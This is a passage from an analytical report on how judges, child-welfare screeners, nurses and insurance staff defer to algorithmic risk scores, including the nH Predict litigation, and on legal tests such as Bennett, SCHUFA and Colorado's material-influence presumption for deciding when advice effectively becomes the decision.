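Supervisors make the final decision, but to reject a flag they have to write an explanation, which staff found tedious. The explanation was partly meant as feedback for the people who maintain the tool, but when they replied, they tended to explain why the score had been right. Some staff gave up on giving feedback, and staff thought they disagreed with the tool less than they used to.

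Supervisors also felt pressure from the caseworkers who carry out investigations. To avoid burdening them, one supervisor decided not to investigate a report with a score of 13. Caseworkers had complained to this supervisor about investigations approved only because of a high score. Those decisions were hard to explain to caseworkers, who can't see the scores. Child-welfare staff elsewhere described a similar burden in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), where 12 of 20 participants said that a legally required algorithm for foster youth had added to the frustrations of a specialist team that lacked the resources to handle all the cases the algorithm produced.

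The county tells its staff little about how the model works, in case they manipulate it, so workers experimented. They guessed scores before running the tool, and ran it with and without a particular relative to see how much difference that person made. They were mostly trying to understand the tool, not manipulate it. But one worker avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them if that might raise the score unfairly. A count of overrides would not include this, just as it would not include a Spanish police officer's revised answers.

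The interviews also help explain how screeners had coped with the county's earlier scoring fault. Screeners often had information that the model didn't take into account. They might know, for example, that a score was higher because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, or that separated parents kept reporting each other during a custody dispute. Staff who could spot a misleading score this way might still accept it if they thought they had rejected too many scores that month.

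### What nurses report

Good figures on how many nurses have followed an alert they thought was wrong are hard to find. The closest come from an early 2024 survey of more than 2,300 members of National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union. Where employers used scores to predict complications or a patient's outcome, for example, 40 percent of nurses said they couldn't change a score to reflect their own judgment. Where software assessed patients from images and sound, for example to rate pain or wounds, 29 percent said they couldn't change its assessments. These percentages could be too high, because the union was campaigning for tighter rules on hospital AI and members who disliked the technology may have been more willing to respond.

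A nurse who can't lower a patient's risk score may still be free to decide that the patient is fine, but her judgment counts for less when the hospital acts on the score directly. Half of the respondents said their employer used software to estimate how ill patients were and how many hours of nursing they would need, and 69 percent of those nurses said its ratings didn't match their own. If managers set staffing levels by the software's ratings, the nurse on the ward has no recommendation to reject.

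The union's executive director, Castillo, has claimed that hospitals use AI to replace registered nurses with cheaper staff who follow algorithmic instructions. If she is right, a hospital can make advice binding by giving it to people with less training, who may not know enough to reject it. The union also warns, according to 404 Media, that automated monitoring would force nurses to respond to "excessive, if not faulty, alerts". This complaint is mainly about time, since even an alert that a nurse dismisses takes her away from another patient.

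More recent surveys add little. In AMN Healthcare's *Survey of Registered Nurses 2025* (2025), 28 percent of nurses said they were familiar or very familiar with AI in healthcare, so nurses answering questions about "AI" may not be thinking of the alerts they see every day. Berlin and Murphy (2026), in *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing*, draw on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and list clear accountability among the conditions for wider use. Schellmann (2026) writes in *AI enters the exam room* that when alerts misfire, "nurses still carry the risk". A nurse worried about this might follow an alert to protect herself, or reject it because she would have to answer for any harm from following it.

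Individual stories are hard to interpret. *Nurses raise alarms over AI replacing critical care judgment*, a secondhand summary of an Associated Press report, mentions an emergency nurse in Nevada whose hospital's system wrongly flagged a patient for sepsis, nearly leading to an excessive dose of fluid. The summary omits who wanted to give the dose and why, so it is better evidence that alerts can be dangerous than that staff feel bound by them.

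### How common each motive is

The table sorts the reasons people gave in these studies. The first row combines people who trusted a score with people who used it to settle a doubtful case, although the second group may not have thought the score especially accurate.

| Motive | Example | How many reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in accuracy | A judge who trusted the tool over gut feeling when releasing people | 63% of judges often or always agreed with scores; 8 of 13 Allegheny staff used the score when unsure or, in one case, hurried |
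| Fear of liability or discipline | Allegheny staff who thought managers were counting overrides | "Several" of 13 |
| Lack of time | Judge Brown going straight to the number | No count for judges; 1 of 13 in Allegheny |
| Cover against blame | Judge Hall citing the score when a victim wanted detention | No count |
| Felt duty | Allegheny screeners asking whether they had to investigate | No count |

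These figures aren't enough to rank the motives. Belief in accuracy has the largest number only because a national survey measured agreement, and a judge who agrees with a score may have reached the same view without it. Fear of liability, in the narrow sense of fear of lawsuits, hardly appears in the accounts of judges and child-welfare staff, who worried instead about voters, newspapers and managers. Felt duty is especially hard to separate from fear. A screener who asks "do I have to?" may want to know what the county is entitled to require or what will happen to her if she refuses, and whether anyone has de facto authority over her depends partly on which she means.

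People's own accounts of how much they defer to an algorithm are also unreliable. One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener see a high score and switch from closing a report to recommending an investigation, explaining, "I have to recommend it". The score was too low for a mandatory flag, so the recommendation wasn't required. Another screener said that allegations had no effect on the score, then saw it rise after new allegations were entered. The county's review, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, also examines discrepancies between the perceived and actual effects of such models.

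Judges take pride in their independence, which gives them a reason to play down a tool's influence. Seven of Pruss's 15 judges said their own sentencing was better than other judges'. An admission of deference is therefore usually better evidence than a denial, and Judge Hall had little to gain by revealing that he used scores as an excuse. The accounts of Allegheny staff who described pressure from managers are harder to assess. Many of these staff disliked the tool, and someone who regrets an unnecessary investigation may find it easier to blame the analytics team than to admit having trusted the score.

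## Lawsuits and investigations in health insurance

Staff can describe only the pressure they notice and are willing to talk about. A court or a legislature can force a company to hand over targets, emails and training slides, which may reveal orders that don't appear in decision records or interviews. But lawyers and investigators pursue companies they already suspect, and they quote the documents that help their case. Their findings can show that a practice existed, but not how common it was.

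The most complete example is nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group bought in May 2020. naviHealth manages care for Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers offer as an alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, so they keep more money if they pay for less care.

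### Who decides when a stay ends

The tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others. The dispute mostly concerns skilled nursing facilities, where people recovering from a stroke or a fracture get daily nursing or therapy. A naviHealth care coordinator, usually a nurse or a therapist, follows each patient's stay and may extend coverage but not end it. If the coordinator can't establish that the stay still meets Medicare's criteria, she refers the case to a medical director, a physician who decides whether to end coverage.

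UnitedHealth Group maintains in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and the sworn declarations filed with it that only medical directors deny care and that they don't rely on nH Predict. The company acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help set when they review whether a stay should continue, but says each coordinator makes the final decision on her schedule. A company spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called the tool "a guide" that helps families and caregivers plan.

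The families who sued in November 2023 describe something much closer to an order. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* reports the allegation that the insurer declared him fit to go home after about two and a half weeks of physical therapy, although a therapist's notes described his muscles as paralyzed and weak. He lost his appeal, and his family paid about $150,000 for him to stay in the facility until he died about a year later.

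### From a prediction to a performance target

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported on internal documents in which managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, dates the target to 2023 and adds that staff who missed it risked discipline. The plaintiffs allege that the company disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the predictions, even when a patient needed more care, and that it told staff not to show the predictions to patients or their doctors.

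If these accounts are right, the advice became binding in stages. The software made a prediction for each patient, managers made the predictions a standard for judging coordinators, and supervisors enforced it. The physician's signature was still the formal decision.

For a patient with a predicted stay of 17 days, a 1 percent target allows about four hours either way, so managers presumably applied it to an average. A coordinator with 50 such patients, whose predicted stays total 850 days, could exceed that total by 8.5 days. If one patient caught an infection and needed ten more days, she would miss the target unless someone else left early. No rule forbids her from extending any particular stay, but each extension leaves fewer extra days for other patients who might need them. By contrast, a Kentucky judge who rejected a recommendation had to explain only that decision.

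The coordinator can't end a stay, but she can schedule a review for the predicted discharge date and refer the case to a medical director. Even a director who never looks at the prediction might see mainly patients whom coordinators referred because of it. The director could reject unjustified referrals, so how often directors extend referred stays matters a great deal. No public data show how often this happens.

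A single case illustrates the difficulty. In *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report for the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the majority staff describe a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019 with a prediction of 16.6 days. The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. This looks like obedience to the software, but a coordinator who scheduled a review for the predicted date would also produce denials on that date, even if the physician judged every case independently. (By UnitedHealth Group's account, naviHealth didn't start this work for its plans until July 2019, so the case may tell us about naviHealth's work for another insurer.)

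As in the hospital example, the wording of reprimands would help show whether naviHealth claimed authority over coordinators or only threatened their jobs. Such records may be hard to find. A human resources director declared that the company's personnel records don't include managers' notes, generally omit informal reprimands, and may record a dismissal only with a code such as "involuntary".

### What the Senate staff found

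The Senate staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth Group's insurance business), Humana and CVS. Their clearest findings concern prior authorization, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether to pay for it. UnitedHealthcare initially denied 8.7 percent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the denial rate rose from 1.4 to 12.6 percent. The company's overall denial rate rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent, so the published totals did not show the change.

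These figures show a large change in decisions, but they don't isolate the effect of nH Predict. They count patients whom the insurer refused to admit to a facility, while the reported target was for how long patients stayed. The timing is also unclear, because the Senate staff link the rise to a transfer of this work to naviHealth in 2021, but the company says naviHealth started it in 2019.

Managers can also raise denial rates through training alone. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with especially complex needs, rose by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022. In late 2021, a medical director led two sessions in which more than 100 reviewers judged sample cases, and in both sessions the correct answer was to deny. Part of the rise was a return to normal after the pandemic, but the training may also have contributed.

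The internal documents are most useful where they record what managers knew about a tool. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a different model, which sorted requests into automatic approvals and cases for staff to examine. Minutes of a committee meeting recorded faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The committee heard that reviewers were finding evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. That may be true, but the reviewers may also have treated the lack of an automatic approval as advice to deny, as Virginia's judges seem to have treated a blank checkbox as advice against diversion.

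CVS's documents show how money can influence the choice of a threshold. The company tested two settings of a model that predicted whether its staff would approve a request for inpatient care. The setting designed to maximize savings saved a net $3.6 million on Medicare Advantage requests. The one designed to maximize automatic approvals lost more than $400,000, because it approved more requests that staff thought they should deny (2.1 percent instead of 1.5). CVS didn't use the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities. It said its technologies couldn't issue final denials, though the staff who issued them could see the recommendations.

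The Senate report adds little on the most important allegation. The staff mention performance goals that tied UnitedHealthcare's reviewers to an algorithm, but they cite news reports for this, not company documents. They also quote notes from a 2022 presentation in which a coordinator uses nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after the hospital. Nobody has established who wrote the notes, and UnitedHealthcare told the staff that the notes were wrong if they implied that the algorithm made admission decisions.

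### The 90 percent error rate

The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, meaning that patients eventually won 90 percent of the denials they appealed. They also say that only about 0.2 percent of patients denied care appealed, or two in every 1,000, so the error rate is almost no evidence of how many of the other 998 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some may win because they send in records that the first reviewer never had.

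Wider figures suggest that the problem goes beyond one tool. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that across Medicare Advantage in 2023, patients appealed about 12 percent of denials and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. Federal investigators found that insurers reversed about 95 percent of appealed denials for skilled nursing, and 97 percent of those that naviHealth had processed. The two-point gap is weak evidence against nH Predict in particular. But the high reversal rates suggest that many first decisions don't hold up on review, as one would expect if the first reviewers were following a target or just working too fast.

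### What is alleged, admitted and found

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule the reviews that can end a stay | Admitted by UnitedHealth Group |
| Staff ran nH Predict reports when referring admission requests to physicians, until May 2023 | Admitted by UnitedHealth Group, which denies that physicians relied on the tool |
| UnitedHealthcare's denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold from 2019 to 2022 | Found by Senate staff in the company's data |
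| Managers set a target of staying within 1 percent of predictions | Reported by STAT from internal documents; no court has ruled on it |
| The company disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from predictions | Alleged by the plaintiffs |
| nH Predict, not physicians, decided coverage | Alleged by the plaintiffs, denied by the company, undecided |

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit against UnitedHealthcare because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the lawsuit may eventually settle whether it kept that promise. This is narrower than the general legal question of when a tool has in effect made a decision.

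UnitedHealth Group argued that it shouldn't have to disclose how it evaluated coordinators, because coordinators don't deny care. It offered evidence that medical directors' pay didn't depend on how many requests they denied. But if the target worked as the plaintiffs describe, it influenced the coordinators, so evidence about medical directors' pay wouldn't show its effect. A magistrate judge's *Order* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required the company to produce documents about the evaluation, pay and discipline of both coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. The company also had to disclose how it had developed nH Predict and what its internal AI review board had said about the tool, but not the tool's data, rules or source code.

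UnitedHealth asked for more time to hand over the documents, and the judge gave it until 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. Much of the material may remain confidential between the parties, so the public could still see only the passages that each side quotes.

In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about procedure. UnitedHealth Group wanted to add a defense based on the "filed-rate doctrine", which generally stops courts from awarding damages over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company had known of their theory of damages since 2023. As of the August filing, the court had not ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage or whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of all affected members.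 An *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 14 September to submit expert evidence on the second question.

### Denials signed in batches at Cigna

In the nH Predict case, the plaintiffs allege that pressure on coordinators influenced what physicians signed. Cigna, another large insurer, is accused of having physicians sign denials without looking at the claims. Its PxDx system checks whether Cigna covers a procedure for the diagnosis on the claim, and if not, a physician signs the denial. The plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit allege that Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* traces the public criticism to a 2023 report by the news organization ProPublica, which alleged that Cigna had used PxDx to deny thousands of claims, sometimes within seconds.

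Cigna has replied that the system only matches billing codes for common, inexpensive procedures. The company says the check takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care as a result. Patients may still get unexpected bills.

A physician who signs a denial every second can't have read any of the files. She doesn't need a target or a fear of discipline to go along with the algorithm. She is like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss, except that the boss chooses which proposals to examine, while the workflow may determine which files she examines. If PxDx only compares codes, a physician may have little to judge, and her signature adds only her name to the decision.

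### Laws that require a clinician's decision

Lawmakers have mostly responded by regulating denials. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage that took effect in 2024 require insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, not on an algorithm that ignores them. A physician or another suitable professional must also review each denial. In a February 2024 memo that addressed the nH Predict problem almost directly, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers they could use software to predict how long a patient would stay, but couldn't end coverage because of the prediction alone.

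California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. It also prohibits insurers from basing such a decision solely on data about groups of patients. Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. According to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, it requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

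Requiring individual review would rule out signing unread denials in batches, but it would do less about a target like the one at naviHealth. UnitedHealth Group already says that a physician reviews every possible denial individually, and that could be true even if coordinators refer patients mainly to keep their averages down. To stop this, a regulator would have to look at how the insurer rates its coordinators.

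The word "solely" is also weak, because a physician who glances at the chart for a few seconds before accepting an algorithm's recommendation has arguably not relied solely on the algorithm. Knight, writing for a company that serves health plans, says most plans can produce a log entry showing that somebody looked at a decision, but far fewer can show the data, rules and recommendation that the reviewer had at the time. Without those, it is hard to check whether the reviewer's judgment was independent.

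### Whether practice has changed

UnitedHealth Group has acknowledged that naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports for admission requests in May 2023. The company hasn't given a reason, but outside pressure is a plausible cause, since STAT had published its first investigation in March, the government had published the new Medicare rules in April, and the Senate inquiry began in May. In February 2026, coordinators were still using the tool to schedule reviews of ongoing stays.

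A drop in denials would be better evidence of change than a new workflow. But at the time of the Senate report, insurers didn't have to report denial rates to regulators by type of care, so UnitedHealthcare's rate for nursing facilities could rise ninefold without showing in its reported total. In August 2024 the Medicare agency proposed collecting these figures. Senators have since asked the same three insurers for more records, after further federal reports on denials of care after hospital stays, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

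## How courts and regulators decide that advice was in effect the decision

The new health insurance laws require a physician to decide. Such a requirement is useful only if a court can tell when she has left the decision to something else. Judges faced this problem long before it involved software, in disputes over officials who followed other officials' advice.

### An opinion the agency was free to ignore

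*Bennett v. Spear* (1997) concerned advice that the US Fish and Wildlife Service gave to another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation. The Bureau ran a large irrigation project in Oregon and California and had to consult the Service about two endangered species of fish. The Service advised that the project would probably jeopardize the fish unless the Bureau kept more water in certain reservoirs, and the Bureau agreed. Ranchers and irrigation districts who expected to lose water sued. The government argued that they had no case against the Service because the Bureau had made the decision.

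The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Scalia wrote that an adviser can be responsible for harm it causes through its "determinative or coercive effect" on someone else. The Bureau was technically free to reject the opinion, but it would have had to justify disagreeing with the Service, which was the expert on the subject. Its employees would also have risked fines and prison if the fish came to harm. Meeting the Service's conditions protected them from those penalties, and the Service had told the Bureau that the conditions were "nondiscretionary".

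The opinion therefore combined the two kinds of pressure in the economists' models, a penalty for departing from advice and protection for following it. The Court contrasted it with reports that have no legal consequences for the official who receives them. But the ruling only let the ranchers' lawsuit go ahead, and the Court didn't need to find that the Bureau had stopped using its own judgment.

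### A minister who bound himself

In *H Lavender and Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig sand and gravel from good farmland in Surrey. The local authority refused permission, and the company appealed to the housing minister, who rejected the appeal because the agriculture minister opposed the plan. Nobody had threatened the housing minister. His letter explained that his policy was to release such land only if the agriculture minister did not object.

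Mr Justice Willis struck the decision down. He accepted that the housing minister could have a policy and could give the agriculture minister's opinion great weight. But under this policy, no argument for the gravel pit could succeed as long as the agriculture minister objected. The agriculture minister had in effect decided the appeal, which Parliament hadn't given him the power to do.

In Raz's terms, the housing minister had treated the objection as a pre-emptive reason. Under the ruling, an official with a legal duty to decide may not do this, even willingly, if it leaves him nothing to decide. Breaches are hard to prove, however. The minister lost because his letter openly stated his policy. If he had written that he had weighed the objection and found it convincing, the same refusal might well have survived. An agency that always follows its software could avoid the same outcome by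 never putting that policy in writing.

### Sentencing scores and written warnings

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied a similar concern to an algorithm. Eric Loomis denied taking part in a drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its method secret, so he couldn't check the score.

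The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score may help a judge assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but it can't be the determining factor. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court required any presentence report with a COMPAS score to include written warnings, among them that COMPAS's developer doesn't disclose how it weighs each factor, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that some studies suggest the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

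The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. The trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the court accepted that his other reasons were sufficient. But nobody, including the judge, can check that claim. A high score may make a file look worse, and most files contain enough to support a range of sentences. Courts can use the requirement for independent reasons to test whether a sentence is defensible, but not to determine whether the score led to it.

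The warnings are even weaker as a means of enforcement. An unsigned 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that they were unlikely to make judges much more skeptical, because they don't indicate how serious each problem is and do nothing about the pressure on judges to use the tools. The experiments with physicians give some support to this view. General training didn't stop physicians from following bad advice, but warnings about particular recommendations seemed to help. The Wisconsin warnings are the same in every case, so a judge can't use them to tell which scores to distrust. An appeal court can confirm that the warnings were in the report, but not that anyone took notice of them.

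### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent. An organization can also avoid the ban by putting a person at the end of the process, so it matters how much that person must do.

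In the SCHUFA case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, one company calculated the score and a person at another made the final decision. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline and said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

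The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to sign a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. It also worried that if only the lender's official decision counted, nobody would have been obliged to explain an automated decision to the applicant. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have owed her such an explanation only if it had made a decision itself.

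This reasoning doesn't depend on why lenders follow the score. A loan officer who fears her manager and one who has found the score reliable may both draw strongly on it. However, the Court didn't say how strongly a lender must draw on the score for it to count as the decision. A finding of "almost all cases" measures how often lenders' decisions match the score, and lenders might have refused many of the same people without it.

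### Meaningful human involvement in Europe and the UK

The Court of Justice added to the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court said she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claims that this would reveal trade secrets, it must show the alleged secrets to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

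Other cases depend on what the human did. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber had dismissed drivers automatically after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown this review to be much more than symbolic. European data protection authorities had already advised that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The EU's AI Act addresses the same concern at an earlier stage, by requiring high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and reject an output.

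In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even where a person could have made it. Companies would then have less need to prove that their reviewers actually review decisions, since more decisions could lawfully be made without them.

The UK has already rewritten its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Companies may now make most such decisions if they tell the person concerned and let her contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about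 particular cases.

### Colorado's presumption

All these tests require evidence of how much the advice influenced the decision, and the organization has most of that evidence. Colorado has tried to solve this problem by making the organization prove that the influence was small.

Colorado's law on automated decision-making, passed in May 2026, covers decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), it applies only when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner notes in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) that the law has no general exception for decisions a person reviews.

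Deciding whether an output affected the outcome is the influence-rate problem applied to a single case. The Colorado attorney general's staff changed their approach to this problem as they drafted the rules. The August draft, in the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), listed four things to consider, including whether the decision matched the output and whether the decision-maker had seen the primary evidence or only the output. Business groups objected to giving weight to a match. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* warned that the looser of two proposed standards could apply to people who had independently reached the same conclusion as the software. The October draft nevertheless presumed influence when the decision was consistent with the output and the decision-maker had either seen the output or seen material the tool had screened,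 according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). At a hearing later that month, speakers still disagreed about cases in which the software and an independent reviewer agree, as reported in The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

The state adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main provisions. The rules presume material influence if the tool produces a "rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". On this wording, seeing the output is enough to trigger the presumption. This is reasonable because a decision can depart from advice and still be heavily influenced by it. Suppose a manager's favorite candidate is ranked ninth and she hires the one ranked second.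 She has rejected the top recommendation, but the ranking may be why she did not hire her favorite.

An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided:

- she independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
- she had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- she had the expertise and the authority to carry out her own review
- the employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output

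In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption still applies because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. She couldn't rebut it if she had hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

Most of this evidence shows that the manager was able to disagree, and only the last item shows that anyone did. A manager could study every file and still defer to the ranking whenever the choice was close. Her employer would then have good evidence for a rebuttal, even though the tool had decided her closest cases. The October draft included another useful item, whether the employer told staff in internal documents to treat the output as authoritative. Such instructions, like a hospital's disciplinary letters, would bear directly on whether the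 employer claims authority for the tool.

The requirement for time is also demanding. Staney notes that employers bought these tools so that recruiters could get through applications faster, and that Colorado now counts that speed against them. Employers might respond by showing managers the ranking only after the managers have chosen, but that may not be enough if the software has already removed some applicants. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) lists filtering the information a manager considers as a separate form of material influence.

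If an employer fails to rebut the presumption, the law covers its tool, but this doesn't mean that the employer has discriminated or broken the law. The employer must then explain the tool's role to a rejected candidate within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable. AI "may not assist" with that review. Mondaq also reports that the law generally exempts organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and that the attorney general's office says the law doesn't apply to state and local governments. It would therefore not cover most of the judges, caseworkers and nurses in the studies described earlier.

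The rules were not yet final in early December. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general first had to issue a formal opinion on them, and they become final 20 days after publication. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may come later. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court and has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask for an order blocking it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and an existing court order bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

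### California's narrower test

California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only when a tool "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a tool does this when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret and use the output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

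These conditions resemble Colorado's evidence for a rebuttal, but a California business is outside the rules if its reviewer meets them, whereas a Colorado business is covered by the law unless it can show evidence that it shouldn't be. A reviewer can meet California's conditions without ever having rejected a recommendation, since her record isn't part of the test.

| Test | What it mainly looks at | What follows if the advice had too much influence |
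|---|---|---|
| *Bennett* | The legal consequences of rejecting the advice | People harmed by the decision can sue the adviser |
| *Lavender* | Whether a policy left the official anything to decide | The court cancels the decision |
| *Loomis* | Whether other reasons support the sentence | The defendant has grounds for an appeal |
| SCHUFA | How strongly the lender draws on the score | The limits on automated decisions apply to the credit agency |
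| UK Act of 2025 | Whether human involvement was meaningful | The person can contest the decision and obtain human intervention |
| Colorado | Whether the decision-maker saw the output, then proof of her own review | The employer owes notices, an explanation and sometimes human review |
| California | Whether someone understood the output, analyzed it and could change the decision | The business owes notices, and usually an opt-out or an appeal |

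### A manager who always hires the top-ranked candidate

Suppose a manager fills 20 jobs in a year. For each one, software ranks the applicants, and she interviews the top five, knowing their ranks. She hires the top-ranked candidate all 20 times. She says the best candidate happened to come first each time.

She may be right, but that depends on how often she would have agreed with the software on her own. If she would have chosen the same person 95 percent of the time, and the choices are independent, the probability of 20 matches in a row is about 36 percent. At 80 percent, which is still a high rate of agreement for a choice among five finalists, it is about 1 percent. Her record is therefore fair evidence, though not proof, that the ranking influenced her.

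In Colorado, the presumption applies because she saw the rankings. Her employer couldn't show that she had ever departed from them, but it could offer interview notes and evidence that she had enough time and the authority to choose someone else. Going by the example in the rules, it could probably still rebut the presumption for the finalists. The notes wouldn't help with applicants ranked sixth or lower, whom she never met because of the software.

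California's test is easier for a hiring manager to pass. If she understands the algorithm's ranking, considers it together with the interviews and is free to hire someone else, she counts as involved, even if she always chooses the algorithm's top candidate over her own favorite. She would not count as involved if her boss always reversed her decisions to hire someone else, because she would then have no real authority. Even if the rules did apply, the employer might not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal, since California makes an exception to those requirements for tools that only assess how well applicants would do the job and that work without unlawful discrimination.

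Under the SCHUFA ruling, 20 matches out of 20 look very much like "almost all cases". If an outside company produced the ranking, a rejected finalist could argue that the company made the decision. The employer would reply that the manager also drew on her interviews, and the Court hasn't said how to weigh the two. In the EU or the UK, an applicant ranked sixth has a much stronger argument, because no person considered her.

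*Bennett* and *Lavender* concern public bodies, but their reasoning can be applied to the manager by analogy. Following *Bennett*, a court would ask what would happen to her if she hired the second-ranked candidate. If she would have to justify the choice in writing and take the blame if it went badly, the ranking has a coercive effect. If nobody would mind, her perfect record of following the ranking wouldn't show coercion. Following *Lavender*, the court would look for a rule. An email telling managers to hire whoever comes first would mean that the interviews were only for show. So would a private resolution to do the same, though it would be much harder to prove. She could easily meet the *Loomis* requirement, because all five finalists are probably qualified and she could write down good independent reasons for hiring any of them.

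She may also have followed the ranking because she checked how earlier hires turned out and found that the software had chosen better than she had. The ranking would then have persuaded her without being binding in practice. Whether she was persuaded matters little under the SCHUFA ruling or in Colorado, where the law aims to give applicants an explanation, which they need either way. It matters more under *Lavender*, which lets a decision-maker give expert advice great weight as long as she would still listen to a good argument for another candidate.

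## Whether officials or algorithms decide more accurately

A hiring manager who checks how her earlier hires turned out can't learn how the applicants she rejected would have done. A bail judge has the same problem with defendants kept in jail. PBS Wisconsin described a hearing in Dane County in which prosecutors wanted $300 in cash from a man with three pending misdemeanor cases, and the defense wanted him released without paying. The court official called it "a close call" and released him, in line with the risk score. The court would know if he then missed a hearing, but if the official had kept him in jail, nobody could have learned whether jail was necessary.

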